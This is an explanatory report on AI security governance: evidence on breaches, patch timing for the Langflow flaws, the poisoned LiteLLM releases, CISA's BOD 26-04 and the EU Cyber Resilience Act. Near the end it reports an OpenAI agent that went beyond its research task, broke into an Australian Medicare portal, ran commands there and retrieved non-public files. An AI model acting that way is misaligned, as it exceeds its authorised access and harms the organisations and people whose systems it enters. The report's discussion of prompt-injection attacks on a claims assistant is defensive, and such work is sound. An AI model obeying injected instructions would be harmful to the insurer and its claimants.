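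A survey by the software company Jamf seems to contradict Kroll's, but both could be right, because Jamf measured how much firms used AI and Kroll measured how well they managed security. Black Hat Middle East and Africa's *The governance gap* reports that in Jamf's survey, 19.4% of organisations still exploring AI had had an incident, compared with 27.1% of those that had built it deeply into their work. A third of the incidents were just unexpected bills. About 71 of the 687 respondents were deep users, so their 27.1% has a margin of error of about ten points either way, even if they were a random sample.

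*Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) found much larger differences in governance. It examined public reports of 480 AI incidents from 2020 to 2026, of which the organisations' own monitoring had detected only 24 and outsiders had found 456. For 87.5% of the incidents detected internally, the reports showed at least partial compliance with the EU AI Act's requirement to monitor systems after release, compared with 5.3% of those found by outsiders.

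Much of that gap comes from the method. Mumtaz and colleagues judged whether an organisation monitored its system partly by how the incident came to light, so incidents found by monitoring were bound to score better. They warn that well-governed organisations may monitor more, and that the database probably misses problems that organisations fixed quietly. They also excluded malicious misuse, so the study provides little evidence about attacks, and it covers only organisations that had an incident.

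The Cloud Security Alliance's *Governance Maturity Is Strongest Predictor of AI Readiness and Responsible Innovation* (2025) is about readiness, which is not the same as having fewer breaches. None of these studies measured AI governance and then counted later breaches.

### A study that could settle the question

A cyber insurer with several thousand customers that use LLM agents could test whether governance reduces breaches. Independent assessors would first record each customer's AI systems, permissions and existing checks. The insurer would then randomly choose half the customers to receive a governance team immediately. The team would draw up an inventory, name owners, test the agents and set repair deadlines. The other customers would get the same help a year later. Random assignment would make the two groups similar in company size, management quality and characteristics that nobody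 thought to measure.

Both groups would need identical logging and the same outside investigators from the start, or the group with better governance might notice more of its breaches. The insurer would also record every customer's spending and losses. If the early group had fewer breaches and lower total costs, that would be strong evidence for the governance view. Fewer breaches at a higher total cost would support waiting, at least from the firm's point of view. If the early group produced better documents but had just as many breaches, that kind of governance would be mostly paperwork.

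It is hard to test whether governance reduces breaches, mainly because serious breaches are rare. Suppose 5% of customers would normally have one in a year and good governance halves that. A study would need about 900 customers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If governance only reduced the rate to 4%, the study would need about 6,700 in each group.

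Simulated attacks would give an answer sooner. With the customers' permission, testers could send each agent a harmless imitation of a malicious email and check whether anyone responds within a day. If 60% of the early group and 40% of the others responded, fewer than 100 customers in each group would be enough to detect the difference. This would show whether governance changes what people do, but the larger study would still be needed to establish whether that prevents real breaches.

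Without random assignment, researchers can compare each organisation with itself over time. *Beyond the click* does this for tracking code on hospital websites. It relates the code's use in one year to breaches in the next, controlling for differences between hospitals that stay constant. The same design would suit AI governance, but it cannot separate the effect of a new policy from that of a capable security chief who arrived in the same year.

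### Measures that separate practice from paperwork

Organisations often find it easier to write policies than to measure whether those policies work. In a 2025 healthcare study described by HIPAA Journal, organisations covered 39% of the "govern" function in NIST's AI framework, but only 24% of "measure" and 28% of "manage". A deployer, insurer or regulator could replace each common governance document with a test of the practice it describes.

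| Document | Test of the practice |
|---|---|
| A list of AI systems | Of the AI services that an outside scan turns up, how many were already on the list? |
| An access policy | How many forbidden actions can the agent still carry out when a tester tries them? |
| A rule that changes need review | Of last year's changes to models, prompts and permissions, how many did someone test before release? |
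| A red-team report | How many of the serious findings can the same testers still exploit 90 days later? |
| Stored logs | How many hours pass between a planted attack and a person's first response? |
| An incident plan | In an unannounced drill, how long does it take to switch off the assistant and cancel its access keys? |

A company needs several of these measures, because improving one may not improve another. *Measuring likelihood in cybersecurity* (2025) followed 15 organisations before and after they changed their controls, using measures such as the number of unmanaged devices and how much activity the logs covered. Incidents generally fell, and staff handled the remaining ones faster. One organisation reduced its exposure but did not respond any faster, because its monitoring team had no extra capacity. The study had no comparison group, so some of the improvement might have happened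 anyway, particularly if organisations made the changes after an unusually bad year.

Staff can also learn to satisfy a measure without improving security. A team with 90 days to close its findings can reclassify the difficult ones as accepted risks, and a team that expects a planted email on the first Monday of the month will watch for it. Someone outside the team should choose the test cases and dates, and report accepted risks separately from repairs.

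## How quickly to update software and model components

A company can measure to the hour how long it takes to fix a security flaw, but choosing the deadline is hard. Updating slowly leaves flaws open after attackers have read about them, while installing every release immediately means sometimes installing one that an attacker has tampered with. Model updates are harder still, because a new version can behave differently in ways that even its supplier cannot list.

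### What a fix is for each component

| Component | What a fix is | Who can make it | Main risk of hurrying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving software | A new release and a restart | Supplier writes it, whoever runs the server installs it | Applications that depend on it stop working |
| Code library | A new release of the library, or of a package that includes it | Maintainer writes it, deployer installs it | An attacker has tampered with the release |
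| Downloaded weights | A different file of weights | Publisher trains it, deployer swaps the file | The model's behaviour changes everywhere |
| Hosted model | A change on the supplier's servers | Model company | The deployer doesn't notice the change |
| System prompt | New wording | Deployer | Other answers get worse |
| Filter | A new rule or a retrained filter | Deployer or vendor | The filter blocks honest text |
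| Permission | Removal, or a lower limit | Deployer | Staff lose a function they use |

The deployer can usually change prompts, filters and permissions the same day, but these changes are not equally dependable. Removing an assistant's permission to change bank details prevents it from changing them, whatever an attacker writes. Adding a sentence to the system prompt only makes some attacks less likely to succeed, since prompt injection has no complete fix. A deployer that learns of a serious weakness can therefore remove the relevant permission first and look for a better repair afterwards.

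Model weights are harder to repair than code, because nobody can yet reliably find and change only the weights that make a model follow instructions in, for example, a stranger's invoice. The publisher trains a new version instead, and existing copies of the old one remain as vulnerable as before.

### Pinned versions and retired models

Version pinning means specifying the exact version of a component to use, so it doesn't update automatically. Without a pin, an installer typically fetches the newest release each time it runs. A lock file is a stricter form of pinning that lists every package an application needs, including those that other packages bring in, with a checksum for each. A checksum is a short code calculated from a file's contents, so the installer can reject a file that someone has altered without changing its version number.

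Model companies often offer a similar choice between a dated version of a hosted model and a general name that leads to whichever version the company currently recommends. With the dated version, the imaginary insurer's claims assistant still uses in June the model that the red team tested in February, whereas the model behind the general name might change overnight.

A deployer can pin a hosted model to one version only temporarily, because model companies retire old versions and requests to them then usually fail. The deployer therefore faces a deadline unrelated to its own security. Suppose the insurer's model retires on 1 October, testing a replacement takes three weeks, and fixing any problems the tests reveal could take another four. The insurer needs to start testing by 13 August, or it may have to either use an untested assistant or go without one.

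Downloaded weights never expire, so a company can run an easily manipulated model for years without being forced to change it. This is convenient but can leave the company less secure, because some model updates protect against attacks better than any filter it could add. In the Google DeepMind experiment on prompt injection, Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted attacks in far more scenarios than Gemini 3.6 Flash.

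### Why a new model needs fresh tests

A fix to ordinary software often changes a few lines, and a developer can read them and test whatever depends on them. Training a model changes a very large number of weights at once, so nobody can tell from the changes which answers will differ.

A lower failure count can also hide new failures. Suppose the insurer's old model followed the instructions in 6 of 300 malicious invoices and the new one follows them in 3. If the old model had resisted those 3, the update has fixed six failures but introduced three new ones, any of which a criminal could exploit. The testers should compare the models' results on each invoice as well as their totals.

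The software around the model needs testing too, because developers adjust it to suit the old model's behaviour. The insurer might have a filter that holds back any answer containing an eight-digit account number. If the new model tends to write account numbers as spaced pairs of digits, the filter will miss them, even though the filter and the attack are unchanged. A payment limit enforced by the payment system needs much less retesting, since it works the same way whichever model requests the payment.

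If the insurer cannot pin its model, it can run a fixed set of test invoices every night. Answers vary somewhat between runs even when the model is the same, so the insurer should look for a lasting shift in how many tests fail.

### How slowly organisations update

Verizon's yearly study of data breaches has the most widely quoted figures on patching. According to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR*, the 2026 edition found that the median time to patch a vulnerability fully was 43 days, up from 32 the year before. The 13,000 organisations in the data had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities (KEV), down from 38%. The incidents date from November 2024 to October 2025, so the data predates most of the attacks on Langflow.

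The 43-day median presumably covers only flaws that organisations fully fixed. It could not be the median for a whole set of flaws if 74% of them stayed at least partly open. The typical delay across all exploited flaws, including those that stay open, must be longer.

The share of KEV flaws that organisations fixed fell from 38% to 26% as the number they had to patch rose by nearly 50%, according to *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) by Tenable, a security company that supplied some of the data. For every 100 flaws they faced the year before, organisations fixed 38. They then faced roughly 150 and fixed 26%, or 39. If the two years are comparable, security teams completed about as many repairs as before and fell behind because there was more to do. Such a team needs to know which repairs to do first, and a stricter deadline for everything would not help it much.

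### How quickly attackers move

Prompt patching could still protect against most flaws even though Mandiant's mean time to exploitation is seven days before a fix, because a few very early attacks can pull the mean down. Suppose attackers first used nine flaws 20 days after the fix and secretly used a tenth 250 days before it. The mean would be (9 × 20 − 250) ÷ 10 = −7 days, yet a company that always patched within two weeks would have been in time for nine of the ten. Mandiant's real flaws may be distributed quite differently.

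A median is less sensitive to such extremes. Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026) cites figures from the Zero Day Clock project, in which the median time to exploitation fell from 771 days in 2018 to hours in 2024. Sysdig sells software that detects attacks in progress, which a customer would want if patching had become too slow. Like Mandiant's mean, this median covers only exploited flaws, so it does not give the chance that someone will attack a particular flaw next week.

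### Three Langflow flaws and three kinds of delay

Langflow, the tool for building LLM workflows, had at least three flaws in 2026 that attackers exploited under very different conditions.

CVE-2026-33017 let anyone who could reach a Langflow server run code on it with a single request. The public notice appeared on 17 March at 20:05 UTC. Sysdig set up decoy servers within hours, and the first attack on them came about 20 hours after the notice. Nobody had published a working exploit, but the notice gave attackers enough information by naming the vulnerable address and explaining how code got in. The attackers first ran automated scans to find vulnerable servers. Less than five hours after the first scan, someone was copying the passwords and access keys stored on a decoy.

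A deployer could not have updated to a safe version within those 20 hours, because no official release contained the fix. *Langflow CVE-2026-33017* (Engelberg and Ouzan, 2026) describes how version 1.8.2 appeared to contain it. The release notes mentioned a repair, and both the US National Vulnerability Database and GitHub's advisory system listed 1.8.2 as safe. The maintainers' own notice listed the fixed version as 1.9.0, which did not exist yet. Engelberg and Ouzan, who work for the software company JFrog, ran a public exploit against 1.8.2 on 26 March, and it still worked. Only a nightly build, an automatically built test version, resisted it. The maintainers quickly corrected the GitHub entry.

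Langflow (2026) announced version 1.9 on 13 April, 27 days after the notice. The announcement did not mention the flaw. The release was large, adding a built-in assistant and renaming two data types among other changes, so a careful deployer would have wanted to test it. Langflow recommends in its release notes that users try a new version on a separate installation first.

**CVE-2026-5027** let an attacker write files anywhere on the server. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Tenable, which found the flaw, tried to contact the maintainers three times in January and February, then disclosed it publicly on 27 March. The fix was in the same 1.9.0 release, which The Hacker News dates to 15 April. The Stack says the maintainers took six months to acknowledge and fix the flaw, but January to mid-April is about three months. The six-month figure may include the time until the maintainers confirmed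 that 1.9.0 had solved the problem.

In *Same Target, Different Playbooks*, Reiter, Menjivar and Garrity describe a decoy that the security firm VulnCheck ran with Langflow's older version 1.6.9. An intruder got in through this flaw on 20 May, 37 days after Langflow announced 1.9, and over the next two weeks installed a program to steal passwords and another for remote control. A company with a monthly update routine would have had the fix by 13 May, even if nobody there had read Tenable's notice, but one that took Verizon's median of 43 days would have installed it six days after the date of the break-in.

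Zero Day Initiative published CVE-2026-0768, a flaw in Langflow, in January 2026, before it had been repaired. The first known attack came 232 days later, so deployers had plenty of time to act, but Holm Security found no confirmed fix. Zero Day Initiative listed versions up to 1.4.2 as vulnerable, so a reader could have assumed that 1.5 was safe. An IBM security bulletin describes removing code execution from Langflow's code-checking function, which may have fixed the same flaw. The bulletin uses a different number, CVE-2026-8481, so a deployer that searched only for CVE-2026-0768 could easily have missed it.

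| Flaw | Publication | First known attack | First official release with a fix | Would prompt updating have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-33017 | 17 March | 18 March | 13 April | No, the attack came 26 days before the release |
| CVE-2026-5027 | 27 March | 20 May | 13 April | Yes, there were 37 days to update |
| CVE-2026-0768 | 9 January | 29 August | Unconfirmed | Unknown |

These are attacks on decoys, which their owners leave open on purpose and watch closely. Someone may have attacked a real server earlier without anyone noticing, and attackers might not find an ordinary server as quickly.

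Installing updates quickly clearly helps in only one of the three cases. Keeping the server off the public internet, or behind a login that Langflow did not control, would have blocked outside attackers in all three. But about 7,000 Langflow servers were publicly reachable in June, according to The Hacker News. Jim Sherlock of the security firm ProCircular, quoted in The Stack, says that such tools often sit on public addresses because someone once needed to give a demonstration, and that nobody is responsible for patching them.

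Old flaws still matter. On 22 April 2026, an intruder got into another of VulnCheck's decoys through CVE-2025-3248, which CISA had listed as exploited in May 2025. Attackers apparently still find enough unpatched servers to make year-old flaws worth trying.

### The poisoned LiteLLM releases

An attack made the newest version of LiteLLM, a library that lets programs call many companies' models, more dangerous to install than older ones. According to the *Incident Report* from PyPI, the public store of Python packages, a compromised copy of the security scanner Trivy exposed a token, a secret code that LiteLLM's maintainers used to publish releases. The attackers used it to publish malicious versions. Most malware on PyPI relies on tricking people into installing an unfamiliar package, but LiteLLM already had many users.

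The first warning reached PyPI 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload. PyPI's staff quarantined the package 1 hour and 12 minutes after that, and the total exposure was 2 hours and 32 minutes. Thirteen users sent warnings through a malware-reporting button that PyPI had added in 2024.

In those two and a half hours, people and automated systems downloaded the poisoned versions more than 119,000 times. One company's build system can download a package hundreds of times a day, so the number of downloads is not the number of victims. PyPI used the download count to estimate what share of installations were unpinned. LiteLLM is normally installed 15 to 20 million times a week, or about 1,700 times a minute, so about 258,000 installations would be expected in 152 minutes. The 119,000 poisoned downloads are 46% of that, and PyPI gives a range of 40% to 50%. The estimate assumes that demand was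 average during the attack.

Installations with a pinned version were safe because the installer kept fetching the older release. However, an application's lock file would not necessarily have protected FutureSearch, where an editor plugin had brought in LiteLLM. PyPI recommends a setting that covers everything installed on a developer's machine.

### When three days is too long

A dependency cooldown is a setting that delays installing a new release until it has been public for a set time. PyPI gives three days as an example. The delay gives researchers, who regularly scan new packages, time to find malware, and gives PyPI's staff time to remove it.

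A three-day cooldown would have avoided the LiteLLM attack with more than 69 hours to spare. It would also have avoided a similar attack on telnyx, another popular package, which was available for 3 hours and 42 minutes. But suppose a supplier publishes a flaw and its fix together, and attackers start using the flaw 20 hours later, as they did with CVE-2026-33017. A deployer that waits three days is open to attack for 72 − 20 = 52 hours while the fix is already available. (For CVE-2026-33017 itself this is hypothetical, since the fix took almost four weeks.)

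| Cooldown | LiteLLM and telnyx attacks | Time open to attack, if attackers need 20 hours |
|---|---|---|
| None | Installed | 0 hours |
| 12 hours | Avoided | 0 hours |
| 1 day | Avoided | 4 hours |
| 3 days | Avoided | 52 hours |
| 7 days | Avoided | 148 hours |

A twelve-hour wait looks ideal in the table only because it was chosen to fit two attacks that people discovered quickly. A malicious program that is harder to detect might go unnoticed for two days, and attackers might exploit the next flaw within six hours. No single waiting time is safe against both problems, so it is better to treat the two kinds of update differently.

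A company that uses a cooldown relies on others to find problems during the wait, so cooldowns would be less effective if everyone used them. If everyone had waited three days, the users who noticed LiteLLM's crash would not have noticed it until the fourth day. Cooldowns would still help, because researchers' scans do not depend on ordinary users installing the package. PyPI also has a group of trusted reporters whose warnings can trigger a quarantine automatically, as happened with telnyx.

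### Separate rules for routine and security updates

PyPI recommends combining a cooldown with a scan for known vulnerabilities, so that security fixes do not have to wait. Dependabot and Renovate, two tools that propose updates automatically, exempt security updates from the cooldown by default.

Whether to exempt a security release from the three-day wait depends on how easily an attacker can reach the flaw it fixes. If a break-in through the old flaw and a poisoned release would do equal damage, installing at once is better when an attack during the wait is more likely than the release being poisoned and someone discovering this within three days. An attack during the wait is quite likely for an internet-facing server like Sysdig's decoys, which four addresses probed within 35 minutes of each other. Waiting would be the worse choice for such a server even if one security release in a thousand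 were poisoned (an invented figure). For a flaw that an attacker could use only after breaking into the company's network, both chances are small, and a three-day wait adds little risk.

The deployer often has a third option. If it can put the server behind a login or switch off the vulnerable function while it waits, it avoids both risks and pays in lost service instead. A company could reasonably adopt rules like these:

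| Step | Routine update | Fix for a flaw that outsiders can reach |
|---|---|---|
| On the first day | Nothing | Restrict access or switch off the function |
| Waiting time | At least three days after release | None |
| What to install | Several updates together, about once a month | Only the release that fixes the flaw, with other packages still pinned |
| Confirmation | No warning has appeared during the wait | Someone other than the supplier names the version as fixed |
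| Tests before use | The full set | A short set, followed by the full set |
| Afterwards | Record the new versions | Look for signs of a break-in and replace exposed keys |

The monthly interval is a judgement, but routine updates matter more for security than the word "routine" suggests. The company that installed Langflow 1.9 for its new assistant also got two urgent security fixes that the announcement did not mention.

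The exemption for security fixes leaves some risk, because an attacker who controls a supplier's accounts can call a poisoned release a security fix. LiteLLM's attackers had the token for publishing packages. If they had also been able to publish a convincing warning about the previous version, careful companies might have been the first to install the malware. Asking for confirmation from outside the supplier makes this attack harder, but the confirmation can be wrong, as it was with Langflow 1.8.2. When a harmless test for the flaw exists, running it against the updated system gives better evidence of a fix than a database entry does.

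PyPI also encourages maintainers to use Trusted Publishers, which replaces long-lived publishing tokens with short-lived ones and lets users check whether a release came through the project's usual process. This check would reveal a release published from elsewhere with a stolen token, but it might miss one from an attacker who had taken over the process itself. The deployer can also install an urgent fix first on a machine that holds no valuable keys. The LiteLLM malware ran as soon as it was installed, and it would have found little to steal on such a machine.

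The rules for software updates don't fit model updates well. A cooldown, or waiting period before an update, helps little with a hosted model, because the deployer gets no file to scan and a bad change in behaviour may appear only in the deployer's own tasks. The deployer therefore has to rely on its own tests instead. If it needs to act before the tests are complete, it can reduce the assistant's permissions and keep the old model for a few more days.

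### CISA's deadlines for US agencies

On 10 June 2026, CISA issued BOD 26-04, which introduced a more detailed way to set deadlines for fixing software flaws. The directive is compulsory for civilian federal agencies and voluntary for everyone else. The previous directive gave agencies 14 days to fix most flaws in the KEV catalogue and six months to fix older ones, regardless of how dangerous each flaw was to the agency.

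CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) bases the deadline on four questions:

1. Can someone reach the vulnerable system from the public internet?
2. Is the flaw in the KEV catalogue?
3. Can an attacker automate every step of the attack?
4. Does the attack give total control of the system, or only partial control?

Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026) sorts the 16 possible combinations of answers to four yes-or-no questions into five groups. Each agency has to answer the first question itself, which requires a reliable inventory. CISA publishes the answers to the other three for every CVE number.

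| Deadline | Typical case |
|---|---|
| 3 days, with a check for a break-in | In the KEV catalogue and gives total control |
| 3 days | Not in the catalogue, but on a public system, possible to automate and gives total control |
| 14 days | Most other flaws in the catalogue, and several dangerous combinations outside it |
| 60 days | On an internal system, possible to automate, gives partial control |
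| Next major upgrade | None of the four risk factors applies |

In CISA's first analysis of one large agency, only 1% of the flaws found on individual systems needed repair within three days, and more than 60% could wait for the next upgrade. Ranking repairs by urgency addresses the problem in Verizon's data, where teams made about as many repairs as before but faced a longer list. A company with many experimental AI tools on public addresses would probably have a larger share of urgent flaws.

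The new directive's most useful change for LLM software is that a deadline can apply before any attack is known. Of the 12 exploited Langflow flaws that Reiter and colleagues list, six were not in CISA's catalogue. CISA added two others 118 and 157 days after VulnCheck had listed them as exploited. The old directive set no deadline for any of these flaws until CISA listed it. The new one would give an agency three days to act if CVE-2026-0768 affected its public Langflow server, even with no known attack, because attackers can automate the exploit and gain full control of the server. If the rule had existed in January, it would have required action more than seven months before the first known attack.

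However, a deadline can fall before the vendor announces a working fix. SC Media's *Critical Langflow AI bug exploited within 20 hours added to CISA list* reports that CISA listed CVE-2026-33017 on 25 March and gave agencies until 8 April, five days before Langflow announced the repaired version. The new directive would have set the deadline at 28 March. An agency that rushed to install version 1.8.2 could have recorded the flaw as fixed while its server remained vulnerable.

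Inside Privacy notes that the deadlines change with the facts, so an agency can gain time by taking a system off the internet. This incentive is sensible because the same step would have helped against all three Langflow flaws. But according to Tenable, the most urgent group has a three-day deadline whether or not the system is public. With no repaired release available, an agency could probably have met that deadline only by installing the nightly build or removing Langflow.

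For the most urgent group, CISA also requires agencies to check whether an attacker has already got in. Its guidance tells them to save the contents of the computer's memory before patching, since that evidence disappears when the machine is switched off. It also tells them to finish a report within 72 hours of the flaw's listing. Private companies have the same reason to check because, as Holm Security points out, patching a Langflow server does not cancel keys that a thief has already copied.

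Agencies have 180 days from the directive's publication, until 7 December 2026, to start meeting all its deadlines. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, requires its suppliers to adopt matching rules by the same date. Some private companies will therefore get faster repairs from cloud suppliers without adopting the directive themselves.

### Weaknesses that have no CVE number

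The directive works well for model-serving software and code libraries, but it is much less useful for an assistant that can read the payroll, a filter that does not check emails, or a model that has become easier to manipulate since its last update. Such weaknesses usually have no CVE number, so CISA publishes no answers about them and they get no deadline. Help Net Security's *CISA orders federal agencies to “patch smarter”* reports that CISA acknowledges a similar limit. The directive concentrates on the edge of the network because attackers who are already inside mostly use insecure settings and valid passwords, which agencies have to address by other means.

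A deployer can adapt the four questions and answer them itself. For the insurer's claims assistant, the first question becomes whether a stranger's text can reach the model, and the second becomes whether anyone is known to have used this kind of attack. The third stays the same. The fourth becomes how much the assistant could lose or reveal if it followed all of the attacker's instructions.

For prompt injection, the answers to the first three questions are nearly always the same. Strangers can write to any assistant that reads customers' emails, attackers are known to use prompt injection, and a program can send malicious emails by the thousand. Only the possible damage differs much between assistants, so it should largely determine the deadline. If the assistant can make payments and the insurer discovers that malicious emails bypass its filter, the insurer should disconnect the mailbox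 or suspend payments that day. If the assistant can only summarise letters for a claims handler who also reads the originals, the repair can wait for the next planned release.

The deadline should apply to reducing the possible damage, since the deployer controls that. A security team can easily take away a permission in three days, but it can't be expected to stop a model from ever obeying a hidden instruction in that time.

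## Who should find, report and pay for weaknesses

A deployer that sets its own security deadlines will normally set them to suit itself. It considers its own losses from an attack, but customers and connected firms may also lose money or private records. Governments therefore have a reason to demand more security than a deployer would choose. They then have to decide how to divide the work among deployers, suppliers, outside researchers and the state.

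### Costs that fall on other people

Economists use the term externality for a cost that a decision imposes on people who had no part in it. Suppose a programme of tests on the imaginary insurer's claims assistant costs £80,000 a year and cuts the yearly chance of a serious breach from 4% to 2%. A breach would cost the insurer £2 million, so the tests save it an average of £40,000 a year. That is less than they cost, so the insurer sensibly declines to buy them. But a breach would also cost claimants and repair garages £3 million. When their losses are included, the tests save an average of £100,000 a year, which is more than they cost.

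This limits the case for waiting, since Böhme and Moore's model leaves out losses like those of the claimants and garages.

If the law made the insurer compensate the claimants and garages in full, the insurer would buy the tests without an official telling it to. Liability works less well when victims cannot tell whose breach exposed them, or when the firm would go bankrupt before paying. A compulsory minimum standard avoids both problems, but it requires the government to know which protections are worth having.

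Security can also push harm onto others. A burglar alarm may send the burglar next door, and a firm that hardens its servers may send attackers to its competitors. This displacement matters less for attacks like malicious emails, which a criminal can send to thousands of AI assistants at almost no cost and without choosing between them.

### A simulation of compulsory spending

*Voluntary Investment, Mandatory Minimums, or Cyber Insurance* (Hastings and Sethumadhavan, 2025) tested a compulsory minimum in a simulated economy of 5,000 defenders, 50 ransomware groups and 200 insurers. In each round, a defender can invest in security, buy insurance or do neither. Each group then picks 100 defenders at random and attacks those it can afford to attack and expects to profit from. If an attack succeeds, the defender pays a ransom and recovery costs.

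A defender's strength, p, is its chance of stopping an attack. The average starts at 0.28, a figure from an industry survey, and falls unless defenders keep investing. An attack costs the group 0.857 × p × the ransom and brings in (1 − p) × the ransom on average, so attacking pays only when:

1 − p > 0.857 × p, or p < 0.54

Attackers do not know any particular victim's strength and use the average.

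| Policy | Defenders' wealth at the end | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Free choice | None | Most defenders usually bought neither security nor insurance |
| At least 1% of resources on security | None | Most of the wealth went on security |
| At least 2% | A sizeable part of the original | Attacks soon stopped |
| At least 3%, 4% or 5% | Less than with 2% | Attacks soon stopped, and the extra spending was unnecessary |
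| Compulsory insurance | None | Insurers ended about 10% richer |

With the 2% minimum, average strength passed 0.70 within about ten rounds, while the attackers were still poor. With the 1% minimum, this took about 600 rounds, and by then the attackers had profited from weak defenders for long enough to wear down the strong ones. Defenders also spent less on security in total with the 2% minimum, because the attacks ended so early.

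In the simulation, a breach at one firm cannot spread to another. Firms harm each other only by paying ransoms, which fund later attacks. Hastings and Sethumadhavan list the missing connections between firms as a limitation, and including them would probably strengthen the case for a minimum.

Other assumptions make that case look stronger than it is. Hastings and Sethumadhavan describe the defenders' decisions as "perfect play", but each defender only minimises its expected loss in the coming round, based on the last round's attacks. A defender who planned ten rounds ahead might invest more without any law. The model's inputs are mostly yearly figures, so a round is roughly a year, and defenders who choose freely take about 500 rounds, or roughly 500 years, to lose half their wealth.

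In the main simulations, wealth never grows. When Hastings and Sethumadhavan let defenders' wealth grow by 1% or more a round, it outpaced the ransoms even though average strength fell to zero. They draw no strong conclusions from this and do not report how a 2% minimum would perform in a growing economy. They also say that the model does not faithfully represent the real world.

The simulation shows how a spending minimum can help even firms that already calculate carefully, since no single firm can cut off the attackers' income. The 2% figure, about twice what firms typically spend now, comes from data on ransomware and large companies, so it is not a sensible target for an LLM budget.

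### What European law makes suppliers report

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 regulation on the security of hardware and software products, puts most of its duties on suppliers. Its reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026 and cover products already on sale. Most of its other requirements, such as secure design and vulnerability handling, apply from 11 December 2027.

The Act binds manufacturers. For software, the manufacturer is whoever develops a product, or has it developed, and markets it under their own name. A manufacturer that learns that attackers have exploited a vulnerability in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available. Severe security incidents have the same first two deadlines, but the final report is due a month after the fuller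 notice. The manufacturer must send the reports to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and must also tell affected users.

Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, though small firms cannot be fined for missing the 24-hour deadline. The Act does not cover volunteers who publish free code without selling anything, and it places lighter duties on foundations that support such projects.

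The Act does not mention LLMs separately, so its reach depends on how a supplier sells them.

| Event | Does the Act require a report? |
|---|---|
| Criminals exploit a flaw in a workflow tool that a company sells | Yes, from the company that sells it |
| Criminals exploit a hosted model that the same company's desktop app needs in order to work | Probably, because the Act counts such remote processing as part of the product |
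| Criminals exploit a chatbot that people use only through a website | Probably not, though the EU's NIS2 Directive may require one |
| Criminals exploit an assistant that an insurer built for its own staff | No, because the insurer has not put a product on the market |
| A researcher demonstrates a flaw that nobody has exploited | No, though the manufacturer may report it voluntarily |

The last row matters most for late discovery. The first known attack using the flaw that Zero Day Initiative found in Langflow came 13 months after Langflow had learned of it. Even if the Act had applied throughout, Langflow would not have had to report the flaw before that attack. Nor would the Act have required a report on EchoLeak, which had no known victims. The Act is a tool of reactive security because it shortens the time between the first known attack and the warning to everyone else.

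### Voluntary reporting in the United States

The United States has chosen a voluntary scheme for sharing this kind of information, and its compulsory repair deadlines cover only federal agencies. In June 2026 the government ordered the creation of an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, a body that collects reports from many organisations and passes on what the others need to know.

Companies may share more with a body that cannot fine them, and a voluntary scheme can accept reports of flaws that nobody has exploited. But companies have less reason to take part when their flaws are embarrassing.

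Some suppliers pay people to find flaws and then keep quiet about them. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties*, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft's GitHub each paid for a report of an attack on their AI agents. GitHub first dismissed the report it received as a known issue that it could not reproduce, then paid $500. Anthropic expanded the security advice in its documentation. None of the three published an advisory or assigned a CVE number.

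A supplier does little harm by fixing a flaw without announcing it if the product runs entirely on the supplier's servers. But older versions of these agents were still in use, and a deployer that had pinned one would not learn that it was exposed. The Next Web reports that Guan, a security researcher, is concerned that vulnerability scanners will not flag a flaw without a CVE number. A deployer could therefore scan its pinned versions every night and still miss the problem.

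### The OpenAI agent in the Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from nearly 100 pages of government messages. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of a public model. It tried and failed to get unpublished data from another Australian health agency, then retrieved both public and non-public files from the Medicare website.

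OpenAI later told Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, that the model had found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password. The model had read parts of program files and settings and created a small test file. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model had accessed patient records or passwords. The flaw could have existed even if there were no AI companies, and a criminal could have used it.

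| Period in 2026 | Days | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | 54 | OpenAI recorded the break-in by the end of this period, after reviewing billions of old agent runs |
| 12 August to 10 September | 29 | OpenAI knew but had not told Services Australia |
| 10 to 15 September | 5 | Services Australia found the email and confirmed the flaw |
| 15 to 24 September | 9 | Word reached the prime minister's office, and he announced the breach |

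The government blamed OpenAI for most of the delay. Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the situation unacceptable and criticised the wait and the use of a general mailbox. But Services Australia had set up that mailbox for the public to report security problems, and its staff did not see the email for almost 36 hours.

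In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI admitted that its models had accessed Australian government websites without authorisation, apologised, and said it should have responded better. OpenAI said it had learned of the breach only in August. The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026) reports that the company repeated its admission to Australian lawmakers on 6 October.

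The 29 days are the hardest to excuse, because OpenAI knew that a stranger could run commands on a government server while the people who could fix the weakness were unaware of it. Both organisations failed to detect the problem in the first 54 days. Ax Sharma of Manifold Security, quoted by Coker, thinks other companies should assume that they cannot see what their agents are doing without dedicated monitoring.

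UC Today's *OpenAI, Now Anthropic* reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 records of model tests and found three in which Claude models had interacted with real organisations instead of simulated ones. Two of the three organisations reportedly did not know about the interaction until Anthropic told them.

Australia now plans to make such reports compulsory. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review, according to *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach* (Stanciuc, 2026). AI developers would have to report hacks and other serious incidents quickly, publish their safety plans and let outside experts test their systems. A new regulator could fine them. The rules would apply to companies with the most advanced models, and reportable incidents would include behaviour that conflicts with a developer's intentions, according to *Australia to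 launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (ABC News, 2026). The government expects to introduce the legislation in 2027.

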